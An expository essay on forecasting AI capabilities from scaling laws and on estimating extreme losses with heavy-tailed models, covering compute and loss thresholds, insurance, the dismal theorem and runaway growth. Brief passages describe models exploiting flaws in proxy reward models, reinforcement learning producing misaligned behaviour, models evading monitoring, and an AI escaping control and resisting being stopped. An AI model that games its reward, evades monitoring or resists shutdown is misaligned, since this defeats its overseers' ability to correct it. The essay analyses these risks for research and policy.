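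Whether a change is abrupt, whether anyone could have predicted it, and whether it matters in use are separate questions. Water boils abruptly, but at a predictable temperature. Addition in GPT-3 may have improved smoothly, but nobody forecast when it would become reliable. An all-or-nothing score is often right for practical purposes, since a payment with one wrong digit in the account number is useless even if the other digits are correct. Smooth progress on another measure is reassuring only if someone tracks that measure beforehand and knows what level of it makes the ability usable.

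### How good the forecasts are

Forecasters often predict a model's loss on the correct answers to a test, then use results from smaller models to convert that loss into accuracy. Researchers who did this for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters predicted accuracy to within two percentage points on four of eight standard tests. On the other four, their error averaged 6.9 points, partly because scores on those tests fluctuated during training.

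According to GPT-4's technical report, OpenAI had earlier succeeded in predicting how often the model would solve a selected set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly than the success rate itself.

Tests like these may overstate how well abilities can be predicted, because forecasters often choose tasks that scale well. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in "Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks", re-examined 46 tasks and found that performance improved predictably on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse as models improved.

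Results on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast partly because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. A model can give the correct option more probability than before and still choose a wrong one whose probability rose faster. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers. For example, a model that gives the correct answers to two yes-or-no questions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.45 gets one right, with an average loss of 0.45. A model that gives them 0.55 each gets both right, but has a higher average loss of 0.60.

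Larger models sometimes do worse on a task than smaller ones, which researchers call inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest held in 2022, collected 11 such tasks. In one, the model had to end a famous saying with a different word, and larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending instead. But when Google researchers tested PaLM, which was larger than the models in the contest, performance on six of the 11 tasks improved again. Extrapolation can therefore mislead whether performance has been falling or rising with scale.

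### Reward overoptimisation

Some undesirable behaviour scales more predictably than many abilities do. After pretraining, developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is an imperfect proxy for people's judgement, so optimising too strongly for its score can make the answers worse.

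Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxies on its preferences, optimised language models against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model. One method was to generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy scored highest. For this method, true quality followed

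R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from the original model's. Quality rises, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, the formula has β log d in place of βd.

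Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. A similar law seems to hold without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits methods that train directly on preferences, although the other formula fits them about equally well.

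Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation risks making the answers worse. Extra data raises this limit very slowly. To double the achievable gain, a developer must quadruple log M, which means going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

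A developer could use these laws to decide when to stop, but both experiments used a gold model that could score any number of answers. A developer whose real standard is human judgement would have to collect enough of it to locate the peak. Gao and colleagues also show that if the proxy's errors were independent bell-curve noise, quality would rise more slowly than the proxy's score but would never fall. Quality did fall, so either the errors have some other distribution or the model is finding specific weaknesses in the proxy.

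### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Pretraining loss tells a forecaster nothing about what a model learns in its reinforcement learning stage. Kaplan's reply to OpenAI compares loss with Anthropic's internal capability index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
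| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o, to reason at length before answering. The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss but scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

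The index combines results from hundreds of tests into a single score. Anthropic adapted it from a public index run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Most of Anthropic's tests are internal, so the two sets of scores are not comparable, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation. The public index supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before, with the change coming roughly when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat for much of the period from April 2024.

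Gains from reinforcement learning follow a different curve. In "The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs", Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted S-shaped curves, in which the success rate rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling. They used the early part of a run to predict the rest, up to 100,000 hours of processor time. Some training choices changed how fast the model approached the ceiling, and others changed the ceiling. A forecaster with data only from the steep part can't reliably locate the ceiling.

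Developers can also spend more compute while the model answers. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many people misread OpenAI's charts of o1's score on a mathematics contest against this compute. Only the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, which is not a power law. This pattern has to stop before the score reaches 100%.

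The share of problems a model leaves unsolved can follow a real power law in the number of attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that it is still unsolved after k tries is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. But a benchmark contains problems of varying difficulty. If the density of problems with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, the average share still unsolved falls as k^(−b), because a few very hard problems remain long after the others are solved. The power-law function of k then comes from a power-law distribution of success probabilities. The extra attempts are useful only if there is a way to tell which answer is right, as with code that has to pass a test.

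### Limits based on compute or loss

Legislators have used training compute as a sign of how dangerous a model might be. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and includes compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total.

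Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such rules largely assume that scaling up pretraining is the path to more capable AI. A training threshold also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions, and more efficient training lets developers reach the same ability with less compute. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on Kaplan's post, Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models would fall below California's threshold. Compute is still useful as a first filter because developers can estimate it before training begins. Kaplan also thinks it may remain the most important resource in AI development.

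Pachocki proposed using loss instead. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's measure, but doesn't know what they will be. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase).

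One problem with a shared limit is that companies split text into tokens differently. A passage with a total loss of 90 has a loss of 0.90 per token if it is split into 100 tokens, but 0.69 if it is split into 130, which would already be in Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, and that OpenAI staff quickly replied that this is easy to adjust for. Measuring loss per character would correct for the difference, as long as everyone used the same text.

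Kaplan's three objections are harder to address. The limit would not count reinforcement learning, so it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers could easily evade it by training in a way that worsens the measured loss without weakening the model. It would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

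Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the actual dangers, but developers can measure a model's final capability only once it exists, whereas they can forecast loss before training. Outsiders can't recompute an index built mostly from one company's private tests. Developers could also game capability tests, and Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most alternatives.

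The two kinds of limit would work better together. A rule that applied once a model reached either a loss of 0.88 or an index score of 145 would have covered both GPT-4.5 and o3. It would also remove much of the incentive to switch from pretraining to reinforcement learning, since gains from either would count towards a limit.

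## Estimating extreme outcomes from heavy-tailed models

To estimate how bad the worst AI accident could be, insurers and governments need the probability of events far larger than any on record, which a forecast of a model's abilities doesn't provide. They usually get it by extrapolating a heavy-tailed distribution. They choose a set of comparable events, estimate the tail index, set an upper limit on the size of an event, compute an expected loss, and decide how much to rely on the result. Wars and cyber incidents illustrate the method better than AI catastrophes, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to fit.

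### Comparable events and the tail index

In 2018 Aaron Clauset fitted a power law to the 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, the tail index was 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07, so a war ten times as deadly is about 30% as likely. Extrapolated to larger wars, the fit implies that one in 540 wars above the threshold would kill a billion people in battle, 60 times as many as the Second World War did. Lowering or raising the index by one standard error changes this to one in 230 or one in 1,200. The fit also assumes that wars fought with muskets and wars fought with nuclear weapons come from the same distribution.

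For cyber losses, *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) cites tail index estimates of 0.6 to 0.7, about the same as for nuclear accidents. Henderson and colleagues had a list of only 24 cyber catastrophes from the past 30 years, so they searched insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for smaller incidents that hit at least two organisations, and found more than 150. A policy pays nothing below its deductible or above its limit, so the full loss can't be read from the claims, and they measured each incident by its number of victims instead. The tail index for victims was 0.74. If losses grow faster than the number of victims, say as that number to the power 1.2, the index for losses is only 0.74/1.2 ≈ 0.62.

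Henderson and colleagues then estimated how often to expect an incident 100 times the size of the MOVEit breach, the largest in their sample. Across 10,000 resampled versions of the data, the average wait was 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. A few fits with very long waits raise this average, so it makes the risk look smaller than it is. The average annual probability over the same fits must be at least 1 in 206, and may be much higher. The model also predicts one incident ten times MOVEit's size every 28 years, but the historical list has nine in 28 years. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of the listed losses came before 2005. A lognormal distribution fits their data about equally well and would make the largest incidents rarer.

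### The upper limit

An index below 1 gives an infinite expected loss, which can't be literally true, because there is only so much money in the world. Analysts therefore often impose a maximum, though Chen and Wang warn that this can give varying or even misleading results. Suppose losses start at $100,000 and follow a power law with tail index a, and count any loss above a maximum as equal to it. If M is the maximum divided by the smallest loss, the expected loss, in multiples of the smallest, is

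(M^(1−a) − a)/(1 − a)

| Tail index a | Expected loss, maximum $100 billion | Expected loss, maximum $100 trillion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $63 million | $995 million | 16 |
| 0.65 | $36 million | $403 million | 11 |
| 0.7 | $21 million | $167 million | 8 |
| 1.5 | $0.3 million | $0.3 million | 1 |

With a tail exponent of 0.65, raising the maximum loss from $100 billion to $100 trillion multiplies the expected loss by about 11, while the median stays at $290,000. The whole increase comes from the one loss in 8,000 that exceeds $100 billion, where there are few or no data. An analyst could defend either maximum, since $100 trillion is roughly a year's world output, so the expected loss depends largely on which maximum the analyst chooses.

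Casualties in a war have a natural maximum, which Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb set at the world's population in a 2016 study of conflicts over the past 2,000 years. They rescaled the casualty figures so that this maximum moved to infinity, fitted a heavy-tailed distribution, and converted the result back to get a finite mean. For large conflicts, this mean was considerably higher than the historical average, so anyone relying on that average would underestimate the risk. The long peace since 1945 is weak evidence that the risk has fallen. Clauset calculated that it would have to last at least another century to be distinguishable from chance.

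The tail index, a, also affects whether insurance works. Insurers normally reduce their risk by holding small shares of many independent losses. Chen and colleagues prove that if the mean is infinite, this makes a total loss above any given large size more likely. Splitting a stake evenly across n losses multiplies the chance of a very large total by about n^(1−a). With 100 losses, that is a fivefold increase at a = 0.65, but a tenfold reduction at a = 1.5. Even if losses have a maximum size, a similar result holds when that maximum is high enough.

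### AI losses without a record

Insurers have little experience of AI catastrophes and mostly avoid covering them. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), exclusions and limits on each claim leave the economy largely uninsured against such catastrophes. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion, but almost none above that. For comparison, they estimate that the US lost roughly $150 billion from the 9/11 attacks and $20 trillion from COVID-19.

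Trout and colleagues estimate that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025. Meanwhile, the worst incidents became more serious, from an airline chatbot's invented refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. They warn that losses could become heavy-tailed, partly because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one flaw could hit many customers at once. The mechanism is plausible, but they don't estimate a tail index.

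Trout and colleagues propose that AI developers insure one another through a jointly owned company, with the government covering the largest losses. If AI losses have an infinite mean, Chen and colleagues' results support the government's part of the plan. Companies that each carry such a loss gain nothing by sharing it among themselves, but they can gain by passing it to an outsider with a higher tolerance for risk. The joint company could still help enforce safety standards, as Trout and colleagues think a similar company has done for nuclear power.

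Other researchers borrow or derive a distribution. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, considers a warehouse that replaces its picking system with AI-driven robots. The analyst starts with a distribution fitted to older robots, then adds a small probability ε of drawing from a heavy-tailed distribution instead. Experts choose ε and how heavy the tail is, and revise them as data arrive. Data on ordinary delays will soon let the analyst correct the main part of the distribution, but the tail could remain a guess for decades.

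*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) derives the tail from a model in which damage jumps once some property of an AI system passes a critical value. In the worked example, damage grows as a power of the distance past that value. The damage has a power-law tail only if the distance does, so the heavy tail is an assumption of the model rather than a finding about AI.

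*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes writing detailed catastrophe scenarios and having insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, it asked them to estimate the losses from a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta, with the wind speed specified. Writing scenarios can reveal overlooked events, but the underwriters' probabilities still have no record to support them.

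Borrowing a distribution is easiest to justify when the damage has a similar cause. Cyber losses are a reasonable guide to an outage at a company whose model thousands of businesses use, because in both cases the damage spreads through shared software. They are a poor guide to an AI system that escapes human control, which might resist attempts to stop it. Even for the outage, an analyst should show results for several tail indices and maximum losses.

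### The dismal theorem

So far the tail index has been a number to estimate. The economist Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that uncertainty about a distribution's spread can create a heavy tail by itself. The result, known as the dismal theorem, goes as follows:

1. Let C be future consumption, with today's set at 1, and let Y = ln C. An extra unit of future consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures risk aversion. The poorer the future, the more the unit is worth.
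2. People should therefore give up β·E[e^(−ηY)] today for one guaranteed unit in the future, where E means the expected value and β is a discount for time.
3. If Y follows a bell curve with known mean μ and known standard deviation s, this amount is finite: β·exp(−ημ + η²s²/2).
4. In practice nobody knows s. After n observations many values remain possible, and averaging the bell curves over them gives a distribution whose density falls only as a power of |Y|. That power is n + k, where k reflects beliefs about s before seeing the data.
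5. As Y falls towards disaster, e^(−ηY) grows exponentially while the probability shrinks only as a power. The exponential wins, so the expected value is infinite. More data make the power steeper, but no finite amount makes the tail exponential.

Taken literally, Weitzman's result implies that people should sacrifice everything they can today to guarantee one unit of consumption in the future. He avoids this conclusion by putting a finite but very large value on the survival of civilisation. How much people should sacrifice then depends on that value, much as the expected cyber loss depended on the assumed maximum.

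In *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk of total destruction*, the journalist Ronald Bailey reports that William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that Weitzman assumes societies would spend unlimited amounts to avert such risks. Societies plainly don't behave that way. The infinity arises because the formula makes an extra unit of consumption infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. It disappears if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, but the tail can still dominate the calculation if that limit allows bad enough outcomes.

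*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar sensitivity for AI without using the theorem. Society should accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.0028% if the discount rate is 3%, economic growth rises to 30% a year and risk aversion is 1.5, but far more if risk aversion is 1 or below. Carpenter and colleagues cite Weitzman in their work on AI, but their formal model assumes that losses have a moment-generating function. Power-law losses lack one, so the model excludes the kind of tail the theorem depends on.

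Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify preventing AI disasters, without giving special weight to distant generations. The case doesn't require infinite losses either. Suppose a policy cuts the chance of a disaster that would kill 330 million people by 0.1 percentage points. If each life is worth $10 million, the policy is worth $3.3 trillion. The main difficulty is showing that a policy would reduce the risk by that much.

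### Taleb's precautionary argument

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reject cost-benefit analysis when the possible harm is global and irreversible. They treat ruin as infinitely bad, so no finite benefit can justify any chance of it. Small risks also add up, and taking a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin 10,000 times gives a 63% chance of ruin. In a tightly connected system, failures can spread and produce heavy tails. A history without ruin is weak evidence of safety, because ruin happens only once. The paper concludes that anyone who wants to take such a risk must first show with near-certainty that it is safe.

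This rule doesn't help us choose between two options that both carry some chance of ruin. If advanced AI could cause extinction but could also prevent a pandemic that would otherwise cause it, building it and not building it both have infinite expected loss. The argument about repetition also assumes that the risk stays the same each time. If the one-in-10,000 risk halved after every attempt, the total could never exceed two in 10,000. The argument is therefore strongest against releasing ever more powerful systems without improving safety.

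Taleb and colleagues applied their principle to genetically modified crops, which they would severely restrict, and to nuclear energy, whose harms they consider more limited. Carpenter and colleagues adopt Taleb's "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far, but not the ban. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) applies a milder rule to AI, under which people can ignore a worse failure only if it is less likely. The rule requires them to keep investigating an unlikely disaster but, unlike Taleb's version, doesn't make every nonzero risk decisive.

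### Runaway growth

Another argument about extremes uses a power-law function instead of a distribution. Suppose that output Y grows according to

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Here a and b are constants, unrelated to the tail index. If b = 0, growth is exponential. If b is above zero, the growth rate itself, aY^b, rises with output. Dividing both sides by Y^(1+b) and integrating from a starting level Y₀ gives

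Y(t) = (Y₀^(−b) − abt)^(−1/b)

The bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(abY₀^b), when output becomes infinite. This is called a finite-time singularity. Since the starting growth rate g is aY₀^b, the time remaining is 1/(bg). At a growth rate of 2%, that is 50 years if b = 1 and 200 years if b = 0.25. Real output can't be infinite, so the equation must fail before that date.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve, with b close to 1, to estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. It was still fairly close in 2000, when it gave 6.9 billion and the true figure was 6.1 billion. When the 2026 date passed, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

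The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in 1993. More people have more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology supports more people, so population growth speeds up. Kremer found that growth had risen roughly in proportion to population for most of history. Regions cut off from each other after the last ice age also fit the theory, since the larger ones had denser populations by 1500. In 2020 David Roodman, working for the funder Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to the equation and fitted it to world output since 10,000 BCE. His model's median date for the singularity was 2047.

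Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%. As people grew richer they had fewer children, so extra output no longer produced more researchers in the way Kremer's theory requires. AI could restore this feedback loop if extra output paid for more computers to run AI researchers, whose ideas raised output further. Growth would keep accelerating only if new ideas didn't become harder to find too quickly.

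Bottlenecks could also stop the loop. If AI made 90% of the work in a research project instantaneous but left the rest unchanged, the project would finish only ten times as fast. Experiments, construction and regulation may be hard to speed up. The historical evidence is also weak, because figures for ancient output are largely guesses. Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford, argued in 2020 that a few separate jumps in growth, such as the Industrial Revolution, could explain the record as well as one accelerating curve. A curve fitted to the past can't show that the loop will return, so the argument that AI would restart it needs evidence about automation.

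### Where effort does the most good

Heavy tails also matter to people deciding where to donate or work. In 2013 the philosopher Toby Ord compared 108 health interventions by how many years of healthy life each saved per $1,000. The estimates ranged from 0.02 to 300, with a median of 5, so the best intervention appeared 60 times as cost-effective as the median one. With equal spending on each, the top 20% would produce about 80% of the benefit.

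If the top 20% of options produce 80% of the benefit, the data fit both a power law and a lognormal whose logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.68. The top 1% would produce 53% of the benefit under the power law and 26% under the lognormal. Choosing carefully is worthwhile under either model, but the power law gives much more reason to keep searching for an exceptional option.

People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, often generalise from such figures. Some of them think that a few AI safety projects will achieve far more than the rest, and that funders should therefore search hard for those projects and accept many failures. This could be true, but nobody has measured how much AI safety projects reduce the risk of catastrophe. Citation counts for research papers do have a heavy tail, but they measure attention rather than reductions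 in risk.

Choosing the highest estimate also tends to select the largest errors. In 2011 GiveWell, a charity evaluator, found mistakes in a published estimate that deworming cost $3.41 per year of healthy life. Correcting them raised the figure to about $326, which moves deworming from the top of Ord's range to below the median.

Suppose true effectiveness and the errors in estimating it are both lognormal, with the same spread. The best guess is then that an option that looks 100 times as good as the typical one is only 10 times as good. If the errors have three times the variance of true effectiveness on the logarithmic scale, as they easily could for AI safety, the best guess falls to about three times as good. Extreme estimates mostly reflect real differences if only true effectiveness has a power-law tail, but are mostly mistakes if only the errors do.

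Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea pointed out in 2020 that harm may also have a heavy tail. A project able to change the course of AI could change it for the worse, for instance by making dangerous systems easier to build or encouraging a bad law. If both tails have an index of 1 or below, the expected value is undefined, because it is an infinite gain minus an infinite loss. With less extreme tails, the expected value is finite but can still depend mainly on rare outcomes in both directions. A funder who looks for the projects with the greatest possible benefit should therefore look just as hard for ways those projects could cause harm.
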